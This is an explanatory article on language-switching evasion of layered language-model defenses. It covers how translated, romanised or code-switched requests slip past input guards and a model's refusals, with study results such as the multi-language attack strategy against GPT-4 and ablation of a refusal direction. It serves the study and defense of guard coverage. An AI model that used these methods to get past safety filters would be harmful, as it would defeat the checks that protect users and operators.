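# Language-Switching Evasion of Layered Language-Model Defenses

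## Filters, models and the languages each can read

Language-switching evasion means putting a request to an AI system in a language that one of its safety components handles badly, so that the system gives an answer it would have withheld in English. Public chatbots usually have separate filters in addition to the language model. The model has usually had some training in refusing harmful requests, while one filter checks what the user writes and often another checks what the model writes back. The tactic works because these components were trained at different times and on different text, so the model can understand a request well in a language that a filter barely handles.

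### The path of a request

A tutoring program for beginner programmers is a convenient example because nothing dangerous is at stake. The tutor may explain, hint and help with debugging, but it must not give students a finished solution. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) describes such a system for Brazilian schools, where students write in both Portuguese and English.

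Suppose a student asks for the complete code. The text first meets an input filter, a check that runs before the model sees anything. Here the filter is a list of 30 text patterns, some English and some Portuguese, that match typical ways of demanding the answer. If one matches, the student gets a message proposing to work through the exercise step by step. If none does, the system wraps the student's text in markers that separate it from the tutor's own instructions and passes it to the base model, the language model that writes the answer. The base model has instructions not to give solutions away, so it may still refuse. Whatever it writes goes to an output filter, which in this tutor mostly checks the answer's structure: the right fields, the right lengths, nothing extra. Then the student sees it. (A check on structure is indifferent to the language of the answer, which is a real advantage,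 though it also catches rather little.)

Commercial systems mostly fill these two positions with guards, separate classifiers that label text safe or unsafe. Meta's publicly available Llama Guard 4 is itself a language model, with 12 billion parameters. It receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and it returns either "safe" or "unsafe" with the categories violated. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the guard must be given only the user's side when it classifies a request, but both the request and the answer when it classifies an answer, because the request supplies context. An output guard of this type may therefore have to process two languages at once.

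The service around the guard determines what happens after a text is labeled. In Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, a flagged request produces an error. A flagged answer is withheld or, if the service is already sending it piece by piece, cut off where the filter flags it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request goes through unfiltered when the filter is down or too slow, and the developer has to check for an error message to find out. Some checks run only on requests or only on answers. For audio models, Microsoft's *default safety policies* apply the check for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) only to requests, and the check for copyrighted text only to answers. If one of these checks misses something because it works poorly in some language, the service does not run the same check again at the other stage.

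Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a tighter arrangement from the AI company Anthropic. One guard checks the input, and another rescores the answer after every token (roughly a word or part of one). The researchers compare the layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the holes are in different places, and two guards that both learned mainly from English examples may well have the same holes.

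### Coverage and the coverage gap

The language coverage of a component is the set of languages in which it does its job. For the base model the job is to understand a request and write a usable answer. For a filter it is to tell harmful text from harmless text, which is a different skill. Write M for the languages the base model can use and F for those a given filter judges reliably. The coverage gap of that filter is the set difference

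G = M \ F,

the languages in M that are not in F. If the tutor's model handles English, Portuguese, Spanish and Catalan and its input filter handles English and Portuguese, the gap is Spanish and Catalan. A language outside M matters less here, because a model that cannot follow the request has little to give away. It also follows that the gap can grow without anyone touching the filter: a better model enlarges M, and F stays where it was.

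A filter's reliability comes in degrees, so someone has to choose how reliable it must be in a language for that language to count as covered and belong in F. Reliability also differs by type of harm, so the same language can be in F for one category and outside it for another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards in other languages tended to lag slightly behind those in English, with protection against jailbreaks weakest and protection of intellectual property strongest.

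It also matters who says what is in F. Declared coverage is the set of languages the maker lists. Microsoft states that it trained and tested its Content Safety models specifically in eight languages, that quality in others might vary, and that customers should do their own testing. Elsewhere it says the training data covers more than 100 languages, so the eight seem to be those the company stands behind, not all those in the training data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is more explicit. Its *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* separates languages for which the company tuned and tested its filters from languages it only tested, and warns that the guardrails are ineffective in all others. Coverage also depends on the product tier and the type of filter. For harmful content, the list for one tier has more than 80 entries, 17 of them tuned, while the list for another has three. The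 list for simple word filters also has three.

In tests, a filter's effective language coverage can fall well short of its stated coverage. Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, tested existing guards on unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 29% of unsafe prompts in the multilingual test, and even in English it caught only 60%.

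Some published multilingual scores do not show how well a guard classifies content in each language. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives results for a family of guards on a multilingual exam benchmark, but states that these measure performance in chat and do not directly assess the classification of content against a policy. A guard's score on exam questions in Hindi, for example, does not show whether it flags a threat in Hindi.

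The other term in the subtraction, the set of languages the model can read, is no more certain. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, point out that "language support" can mean the languages a model claims, the languages in which it produces recognisable text, or the languages in which it does real work reliably. They asked five leading models to list their supported languages, using 20 wordings of the question. Llama 4 Maverick claimed between 1 and 183 languages, depending on the wording. They then had it write a sentence in each language it claimed and ran the sentences through a language identifier, which confirmed 134 languages at least once but only English every time. On most of the practical tasks, the models seldom declined to try, even where their results were poor. No major provider publishes a full list for its models, so a developer working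 out G usually has a list of the filter's languages but must guess the model's.

### Why the model outruns its filters

A base model learns from enormous quantities of general text, mostly from the web, and picks up dozens of languages even if nobody planned it. Mukherjee and colleagues call this incidental multilingualism. A guard is trained on scarcer data, examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless under a written policy. Most of these examples are in English, as Shan and colleagues note of the leading guards they tested, and Meta still describes Llama Guard 4 as optimised for English text. Cost also favours narrower language coverage. A guard runs on every message, so its builders keep it small and cheap to run. Even so, the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

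The base model's own refusals have a version of the same problem, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken*. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can follow instructions in some forms of text to which its habit of refusing does not carry over. Their clearest case involved Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as letters and digits. On 32 harmful requests in that encoding, the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave a harmful answer 3% of the time and an unclear one 91% of the time, mostly because it could not read the input. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could read the encoding, and it gave a harmful answer 34% of the time.

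Those models are long out of date, but the argument does not depend on them. Wei and colleagues derived from it the principle of "safety-capability parity", that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a filter cannot flag input it cannot decode. They listed translation among the inputs to which the principle applies, and *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) soon explained its results with translated requests in the same terms.

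Guards need not be limited to a few languages. Sharma and colleagues translated some of their training examples into other languages, and *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents a guard with benchmarks in 133 languages. Without the scores for each language, though, a long list doesn't show that a guard works in all of them.

### Resource levels, mixed languages and borrowed alphabets

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. The usual scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts nearly 2,500 languages by how much unlabelled text they have, using Wikipedia pages as a stand-in, and how many labelled datasets they have in two large catalogues.

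| Class | Text and labels | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none of either | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labels | Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Much web text, too few labels | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Very much text, fewer labels than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
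| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 3 is the most relevant row for the coverage gap because its languages have plenty of text for training a base model but few labels for training a guard. Class 0 languages, by contrast, have so little text that the base model may not learn them either. Joshi and colleagues counted labels for language research in general, so the table probably overstates how many safety labels are available.

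The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how many models it has. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many as Igbo, with about 31 million. Their yearly snapshots show that models became more concentrated in a few languages between 2020 and 2025.

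Safety often declines from class 5 to class 0 in the table, but not for every model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that failed most often in English. Resource level can therefore help testers choose which languages to test, but it can't replace testing.

Code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages within a message or conversation, is normal among bilinguals, and Microsoft describes it as common on social media and in gaming. Many people also type romanised text, which is a language written in Latin letters instead of its usual script, because the keyboard makes it easier. A reader recognises the same words, but a classifier receives different strings of characters and may have been trained on few of them. This is presumably why AWS lists the Latin-script forms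 of several languages as separate entries. Neither habit fits the set notation above very well, since a half-English, half-Tagalog sentence is not a member of M or F, and a filter that covers both languages can still misjudge the mixture.

### Counting the misses

Four rates recur in the research. Recall is the share of harmful items that a guard flags. The bypass rate is the share of harmful inputs that one layer lets through, so for a filter it is one minus recall on the same inputs. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard blocks. The attack success rate is the share of harmful inputs that lead the whole system under test to produce a harmful answer or action.

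An imaginary AI tutor receives 100 requests for full solutions and 100 honest questions, all in Spanish. The input filter flags 60 of the requests and 5 of the questions, so its recall is 60%, its bypass rate 40% and its false positive rate 5%. The base model refuses 30 of the 40 requests that get past the filter and writes solutions for the other 10. The output filter stops 6 of those solutions, and 4 reach a student. The attack success rate is therefore 4%, a tenth of the bypass rate.

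A request that passes one filter has not yet produced a harmful answer, so a bypass rate can greatly overstate how often an attack succeeds. In Maiorano's real tutor, none of the requests that got past the input checks produced a solution. A model may also neither refuse nor comply. Wei and colleagues classed answers as "unclear" when the model had misunderstood the request or strayed from it, which happens more often in languages it knows poorly. A study that counts those answers as refusals overstates the effect of the model's safety training.

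Even a correct attack success rate gives little information about why attacks succeed, so two systems with the same rate in Thai may need quite different repairs. Zhang and colleagues statistically split the rate into the model's general robustness, the difficulty of the particular request, the difficulty of the language, and a remainder specific to that request in that language.

These numbers matter for two groups of users. Some switch languages on purpose to get past a filter, and they need not speak the new language because they can use free translation tools. A much larger group ordinarily writes in, for example, Swahili or romanised Hindi. Yong and colleagues put the speakers of low-resource languages alone at nearly 1.2 billion. People in this larger group get less protection than English speakers when a model produces something dangerous or cruel, and a filter may also block their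 harmless questions because it classifies unfamiliar text as a threat. An average over all users can hide this overblocking almost completely. If nine users in ten write in English and have 1% of their harmless messages blocked, while the tenth writes in another language and has 20% blocked, the overall false positive rate is only 2.9%.

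## Why input filters miss harmful requests in other languages

Input filters classify a request by its words, which translation changes without changing the request's purpose. Simple filters compare the words with a stored list, while guard models learn from labelled examples. Both miss translated requests, but guard models usually catch some of them, which makes their failures harder to diagnose.

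### Lists of words and patterns

A pattern list flags a message when part of its text matches an entry. If the programming tutor's list held only English patterns, a student's request in Spanish for the complete code would match none of them. The filter would let it through as it would an honest question, leaving no sign of the failure in the logs. The tutor's actual list also has Portuguese entries, which helps, but someone still has to anticipate every wording, inflection and spelling. Writing the same words in another alphabet also prevents a match.

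In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested HurtLex, a list of offensive words in more than fifty languages, along with four trained systems. Some of their test statements were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. Others were harmless but looked hateful, such as a sentence quoting an insult to condemn it. The Hindi statements were in Latin letters, but HurtLex's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so the list flagged none of them. In Arabic, it flagged 4% of the harmless statements and none of the hateful ones.

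Hate without marked words is hard for any word list to catch, and this one missed 61% of it even in English. It caught the rest largely through the names of groups, such as "gay" and "black". The same words set off many of its false alarms, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless English statements. Leaving very common words in the list cut the English misses to 46% but raised the false alarms to 70%, so a longer list doesn't help much.

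### A boundary learned in English

A guard does not need an exact match. It converts a message x into a long row of numbers, h(x), which one can picture as a point in space, and computes a score

s(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b),

where the weights w and the constant b come from training and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The guard flags the message if the score reaches a threshold t. Guards that write out "safe" or "unsafe" do essentially the same thing when they choose between the two words. Training adjusts w, b and usually h as well, until the harmful examples lie on one side of a boundary and the harmless ones on the other. If nearly all the examples are in English, training puts no direct pressure on where a request in Khmer ends up.

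Translating a request x into x′ changes h(x) to h(x′) = h(x) + d, which changes the number inside σ by w · d. If d is about the same for every message, all scores in that language shift together towards "safe" or "unsafe". Harmful messages still score above harmless ones, so a separate threshold for that language would fix the problem. If d varies from message to message, the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap, and no threshold can separate them. Researchers measure this separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

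A toxicity classifier tested by Sabadin and colleagues typically scored harmless statements 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for every language, it missed 54% of hateful statements in French and 25% in Portuguese, but it flagged more harmless statements in Portuguese. It also separated hateful from harmless statements poorly in every language, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64 (0.5 is chance), so new thresholds would only have traded one kind of error for the other.

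The clearest evidence that missing training examples alone can weaken a filter comes from *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026), which tested the same Bangla prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and with some words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. A small classifier was trained on one form at a time. Trained on Bangla script, it scored 87 out of 100 on new prompts in that script and 39 on romanised ones. Trained on romanised prompts, it scored 80 on new romanised prompts and 45 on Bangla script. (The score is an average of F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful.) The language and the labels were the same throughout. The underlying model had already learned from pairs of original and romanised text in its general training, but the safety judgment still did not carry over from one script to the other.

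### What tokenisation adds

Before a guard processes a message, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, but words in languages with few tokens in the vocabulary are split into fragments, sometimes single characters. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) compared 111 languages on one widely used tokeniser and found that Hindi needs over four times as many tokens as English for the same content. Odia, an Indian language with its own script, needs about ten times as many, although its texts have a similar number of characters. Many languages with less digital text than Hindi need fewer tokens because they use the Latin alphabet.

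Part of the problem arises before the tokeniser applies its vocabulary. Many tokenisers first split text into rough words by looking for unbroken runs of letters. In scripts like Devanagari and Thai, many vowels are signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode classes these signs as marks rather than letters, so the rule splits words in the middle. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) found this defect in all 17 such scripts that it checked. The number of pieces ranged from 1.5 times the correct number in Tibetan to nine times in Thai, while Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese text had no extra pieces. A token cannot span one of these splits, so training the tokeniser on more Thai would not remove them.

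Fragmentation is probably not the main cause, though it could hurt a guard. A fragment of two letters appears in thousands of unrelated words, so the guard has to piece the word together from its surroundings before it can judge it. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested how well models match names in Devanagari with the same names in Latin letters, which is a simpler task than spotting harm. Two of the models broke Devanagari into roughly half as many pieces as a third, yet their performance gaps were about as large. Automatic romanisation, which reduces the number of tokens, gave no reliable improvement, but the Latin spelling that people use did help, so a familiar spelling seems to matter more than having fewer tokens. There was still a weak link with fragmentation, as the most fragmented names gained somewhat more from the switch to Latin letters.

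### Whether the meaning carries over

English training can still help in other languages if the model represents a sentence and its translation in similar ways. Balani and Panda (2026) tested how well this works in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They recorded the internal activity of two chat models on English prompts, trained a simple classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and applied it unchanged to translations into nine languages. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that did not resemble the harmful ones, the classifier did almost as well in Swahili and Amharic as in English. They then repeated the test with harmless prompts worded like harmful ones (for example, a question about killing weeds). On one model, the AUC was 0.997 in English, 0.993 in French and 0.931 in Hindi, but 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. The other model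 showed the same pattern.

Bad translation does not explain these losses very well. Telugu and Vietnamese prompts survived translation into the language and back about equally well, yet on the harder test AUC fell by 0.208 for Telugu and only 0.019 for Vietnamese. Fragmentation explains some of the loss, since AUC tended to fall more in languages with more tokens per word. Hindi is an exception, with about as many tokens per word as Amharic on that model but a far smaller loss. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of fragmentation from that of a general shortage of training text.

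*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues, by contrast, that models recognise harm in these languages but fail to act on it. In one test, a classifier labelled 84% of harmful Amharic prompts as harmful, but the chat model failed to refuse 52% of them. Balani and Panda object that the harmless half of the prompt collection is obviously harmless, which makes it too easy to tell apart from the harmful half. Their objection seems right for input filters. Real users ask harmless questions that can sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds, and a filter that can only tell bomb-making from cake recipes will either block many of these questions or let many harmful requests through.

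*Minionese* (2026) also found that harmful and harmless text are less clearly separated in lower-resource languages, and that later stages of processing do not restore the separation. Swahili did much worse than other languages at its resource level, so resource level is again only a rough guide. The type of harm also matters. Zhang and colleagues cite Peng and Søgaard's earlier finding that concepts of physical harm lined up less well across languages than abstract ones. In Zhang and colleagues' own data, the prompts with unusually large gaps between languages clustered in categories such as theft and weapons. A guard trained on English might therefore miss translated threats even if it catches translated insults.

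### SEALGuard and the guards it replaced

Shan and colleagues tested existing guards on a much larger scale and built their own, SEALGuard. They took 8,959 unsafe prompts from one public dataset and 18,846 safe prompts from another, and made 1,799 jailbreak prompts from four more. They used Google Translate to translate the English originals into Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog, which gave about 296,000 prompts in all. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, a predecessor of the Meta guard described earlier, flagged 59% of the ordinary unsafe prompts in English and 50% in the other nine languages. It flagged 41% of the jailbreak prompts across all ten languages.

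The following results cover the full test set, including English and all prompt types. The precision values are as published, and the false positive rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Guard | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEALGuard | 97% | 99% | under 1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 49% | 96% | about 1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 31% | 91% | about 2% |
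| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 45% | 36% | about 46% |

The small Llama Guard, in the last row, flagged harmful and harmless prompts at practically the same rate, so its labels were about as accurate as random guesses. It was the only one of the three existing guards whose recall did not fall outside English, but only because it did equally badly in every language. It flagged 45% of the ordinary unsafe prompts in English and 45% in the other languages. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much the same thing on new data in 13 language settings, where the guard's recall and false positive rate both stayed close to 45%.

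SEALGuard's reported results probably overstate its performance. It was trained on 5% of the benchmark used to test it, while the other guards had no such training. The safe and unsafe prompts also came from different datasets, and Balani and Panda warn that this makes the task easier because a classifier can learn to recognise each dataset's style. Finally, the prompts were translated with Google Translate, so they differ from what people actually write.

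SEALGuard was built from SeaLLM, a chat model for Southeast Asian languages. When instructed to act as a guard but given no special training, SeaLLM caught 15% of the harmful prompts. After training on 14,800 labelled prompts, it caught 97%, and a version about a fifth of the size did almost as well. Some of that gain must come from familiarity with the benchmark, but a model can clearly process a language well and still miss most harmful prompts in it.

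### From the first benchmarks to mixed-language tests

In 2024, researchers were still establishing that guards had this problem. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2024) compared four guards that newer ones have since overtaken. One of them, MD-Judge, had an F1 of 92 on toxic prompts in English and 43 on those in other languages. On a set of real chatbot conversations, another guard, Aegis-Defensive, scored 64 in English, 54 in well-resourced languages, 45 in a middle group and 23 in Bengali and Swahili.

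Yang and colleagues found one exception on a dataset called XSafety, where Aegis-Defensive scored higher in other languages than in English. They traced this to the guard's tendency to label text in low-resource languages unsafe, whatever it said. This didn't lower its score because XSafety contains only unsafe prompts, so even a filter that blocked every message would have scored perfectly.

A later test of code-switched requests has the same problem. Several of the same researchers built a guard called MrGuard, and *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) compares it with five others on prompts in which a language model had merged several translations of a harmful request. All the prompts were harmful, so the results don't measure false alarms, but they do allow a rough conversion of F1 into recall. With no harmless prompts to flag, precision is 1, so F1 = 2R / (1 + R) and R = F1 / (2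 − F1), where R is recall. Aegis 2.0, a guard trained only on English, fell from an F1 of 87 on English prompts to 46 on mixed ones, so its recall fell from about 77% to about 30%.

English-only training does not explain all the results. GuardReasoner also learned its safety judgments from English examples alone, but its F1 fell only from 95 to 93. DuoGuard's training included 100,000 examples in other languages, yet its F1 fell from 91 to 71. The difference could be because DuoGuard is much smaller or because GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. MrGuard also reasons, and it lost less than two points. It uses the same base model and English data as Aegis 2.0 but adds both reasoning and 6,000 examples in other languages, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of these additions.

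Newer guards vary just as much. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the largest Qwen3Guard's F1 on harmful prompts fell from 0.77 in single languages to 0.56 with code-switching, while PolyGuard's rose from 0.78 to 0.81. Those code-switched prompts merged several languages into one sentence, unlike the way bilingual people write. When Kabir and colleagues replaced about 40% of the words in Bangla prompts with words from one other language, the miss rates of three existing guards rose by only two or three percentage points. Even that mixture ignored grammar, so neither test shows exactly how guards treat ordinary bilingual writing.

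### Declared coverage and what guards can do

PolyGuard's developers say it covers 17 languages, and Alibaba's Qwen team says its Qwen3Guard family of guards covers 119. Sabadin and colleagues tested PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, along with the word list and the toxicity classifier, in eleven languages, all on PolyGuard's list. Native-speaking experts had written or checked the test statements. As a standard, the researchers used the accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same statements, averaged over hateful and harmless ones.

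Across eleven languages, the five systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were the guards' results in French, where the human labels were unreliable because the annotators had called 55% of the harmless statements hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. PolyGuard's best result was in English, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.99 for the human annotators.

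The guards barely beat chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. In the other nine languages, Qwen3Guard's average AUC rose from 0.65 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.81 with 8 billion. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard also scored 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the statements were not obscure.

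The results call for some caution because all three researchers have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and their paper argues for the general approach such systems take. The test also consisted of hate speech, whereas the guards were designed to judge requests to a chatbot. That may well have lowered their scores in every language, but it is a poor explanation for why the same guard works tolerably well in Polish and hardly at all in Arabic. Small differences between languages mean little because the hateful statements in each language came from only about 20 sentence patterns, but the difference between Polish and Arabic is large.

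A guard's list of supported languages is therefore weak evidence that it works well in them. PolyGuard did worst in languages it had been deliberately trained on. An entry such as "Hindi" also doesn't specify which alphabet the guard can handle. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports gaps of this size for another guard, which had an F1 of 97 on toxic English prompts and 25 on Arabic ones, though on a different set of prompts it scored 83 in English and 52 in Arabic.

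### Misses and wrongful blocks in the same language

A guard can be both too strict and too lenient in the same language. When the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap, any threshold within the overlap misses some harmful messages and flags some harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A guard that flagged a random share p of all messages would have a false positive rate of p and a miss rate of 1 − p, which add up to 100%. The sum of the two rates is therefore a quick check on whether a guard's labels are better than random. These are the sums for the guards that Sabadin and colleagues tested, with the share of harmless statements flagged given first and the share of hateful statements missed second.

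| Guard | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 41.3 + 15.0 = 56.3% | 43.4 + 49.7 = 93.1% | 22.7 + 72.1 = 94.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 26.2 + 8.6 = 34.8% | 28.7 + 63.4 = 92.1% | 19.9 + 77.1 = 97.0% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 + 0.7 = 61.4% | 69.0 + 15.9 = 84.9% | 56.7 + 40.0 = 96.7% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language. It also missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi, and almost three times as much as in any of the rest. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that training data can make these errors worse. If other scripts appear mainly as disguises for attacks, and not equally in safe and unsafe examples, the guard can learn to treat the script itself as a danger sign.

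The Hindi column shows that false-positive counts can mislead when misses aren't reported. All three guards wrongly flagged fewer statements in romanised Hindi than in any other language, and the word list flagged none. But the guards flagged little of anything in romanised Hindi, including hate, so an auditor who looked only at wrongful blocks would mistakenly conclude that Hindi speakers were treated best. Precision can mislead in the same way. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several guards reach high precision in a multilingual test because they flag so little outside English, while their recall drops sharply.

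The Bangla tests show that this also happens with requests to a chatbot, which these guards are meant to screen. When Kabir and colleagues romanised the Bangla prompts, IndicGuard, a guard for Indian languages, wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless ones (4.7%, down from 10.6%) but missed many more of the harmful ones (63%, up from 30%). The larger Llama Guard 3 changed in the opposite direction on the same prompts, missing slightly fewer harmful ones (52%, down from 57%) but wrongly flagging 20% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Most of the harmless prompts were requests from customers for help with a disappointing purchase.

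## What the model does with a request the input filter missed

A request that gets past the input filter does harm only if the base model answers it. The model often refuses, as the programming tutor's model did with requests its filter let through. The refusal rate depends partly on the language, though less predictably than the first studies suggested, and the pattern has changed considerably since 2023.

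### Two conditions for a harmful answer

The model has to understand the request well enough to write something useful, and its trained habit of refusing has to fail. Let u be the chance that the model understands the request and can answer it usably, and r the chance that it refuses a request it has understood. The chance of a harmful answer is then

H = u × (1 − r).

A model that barely knows a language has a low u, so it gives few harmful answers even if it almost never refuses. In a language it knows well, u is high, but its safety training usually works there too, so r is also high. The risk can therefore be highest in languages the model knows only moderately well, as these invented figures illustrate.

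| Command of the language | u | r | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Middling | 70% | 40% | 42% |
| Good | 98% | 97% | 3% |

This can happen even when refusal doesn't lag behind understanding. If r always equalled u, H would be u(1 − u), which peaks at 25% when u is one half. When refusal does lag, which is the mismatched generalisation described earlier, the peak is higher and occurs when the model knows the language better.

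As models improve, languages move along this curve. A language that an older model garbled may reach the dangerous middle, and one already there may reach the safe end, so the risk tends to shift towards languages with less text. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) scored the correctness of answers from two sizes of Meta's Llama on a scale of 1 to 5. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 4.5 in English but averaged only 2.7 in low-resource languages, while the version with 70 billion scored 4.8 and 4.0. The larger model can often write a harmful answer properly where the smaller one would have botched it, so only its refusal prevents such an answer.

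Some recent results show the expected hump. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. Attacks on one of them, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, succeeded 1% of the time in Chinese and 3% in Amharic, but over 20% in two smaller European languages that have much more text than Amharic. Poor understanding is a plausible reason for the low Amharic figure, though not the only possible one. Another model had the opposite pattern, with 17% in Amharic and 0% in Chinese. The hump is a useful way to think about the risk, but it doesn't show which languages a particular model is weak in.

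### How a model can understand and still not refuse

In small chat models, refusal seems to depend on a fairly simple internal signal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, discussed earlier for its claim that models recognise harm without acting on it, isolated this signal in three open models from 2024. The researchers averaged each model's internal activity on harmful prompts and subtracted its average on harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the space of internal activity, and a prompt's position along it serves as a score for harmfulness. Removing the component along this direction while the models processed harmful prompts in well-resourced languages cut the refusal rate to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in the other two, which shows that the signal helps cause refusals.

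Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful prompts in English or French, and often too low to trigger a refusal. On average, the three models refused 88% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, 79% in seven medium-resource languages and 44% in six low-resource ones. They refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished the two to some extent. Adding the missing component back restored many of the refusals, and the low-resource languages needed more of it.

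This is decent evidence that a refusal can fail because the signal is too weak. It is weaker evidence that the models had recognised the harm, because earlier research found that adding such a signal also makes models refuse harmless prompts. The models did not refuse the other 56% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages, but some of their answers may have been confused or useless rather than harmful, and counting only refusals doesn't show how many. Refusal rates also varied widely between models. Gemma 2 still refused 70% in the low-resource group, while Qwen 2.5 refused 29%, although the two were only nine percentage points apart in the well-resourced languages.

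### GPT-4 in 2023

A result from Yong and colleagues made language switching widely known. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful instructions from the public AdvBench collection into twelve languages, then gave them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 without any of the usual jailbreak tricks. After the answers were translated back into English, people labeled each one a success for the attacker if it engaged with the harmful request, a rejection if GPT-4 refused, and unclear if it did neither.

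The requests' success rate was 1% in English, no higher than 14% in any of the eight high- and mid-resource languages, and 53% in the most successful low-resource language. The last column below is calculated from the published rates and leaves out the unclear answers.

| Version of the requests | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
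| Low-resource language A | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Low-resource language B | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Low-resource language C | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Low-resource language D | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |

Language C shows why the two conditions need separate measurements. GPT-4 hardly ever refused in it, and when it gave a clear answer, the answer was nearly always harmful. What kept the success rate down to 29% was that GPT-4 mostly failed to give a clear answer at all. A later model with a better grasp of language C and no better habit of refusing would have been far more dangerous there. (The last column is only a rough guide to 1 − r, since the requests GPT-4 understood may not have been typical of the rest.)

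In its unclear answers, GPT-4 sometimes repeated itself, wrote nonsense, or explained a sensitive word, such as "virus", without giving instructions. It also misread requests, for example by taking a computer script for the script of a play. Quite often it only named the language of the message or translated the message into English. Yong and colleagues did not establish how many of these failures came from GPT-4 and how many from bad machine translation of the request. Even the harmful answers tended to be less detailed than those from a well-known English jailbreak, which succeeded 56% of the time.

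The figure that people usually quote from this work is 79%. It counts a request as successful if at least one of the four low-resource translations worked, so it describes an attacker who tries each language in turn and keeps the best answer. If success in one language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been

1 − (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84) ≈ 84%,

where each factor is the share of requests that failed in one language. The actual rate was a little lower because some requests failed in all four languages more often than chance would produce. The proper comparison for 79% is therefore the combined rate in the other groups, which was 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. Comparing it with the 1% for English mixes the effect of the language with the effect of having four attempts.

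An attacker with a free translation tool can easily make four attempts, though, so the combined rate of 79% is a realistic measure of that threat. It doesn't apply to an ordinary user who writes once, in one language. Some developers now test models in a similar way. In one set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attacks.

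### Several languages in one message

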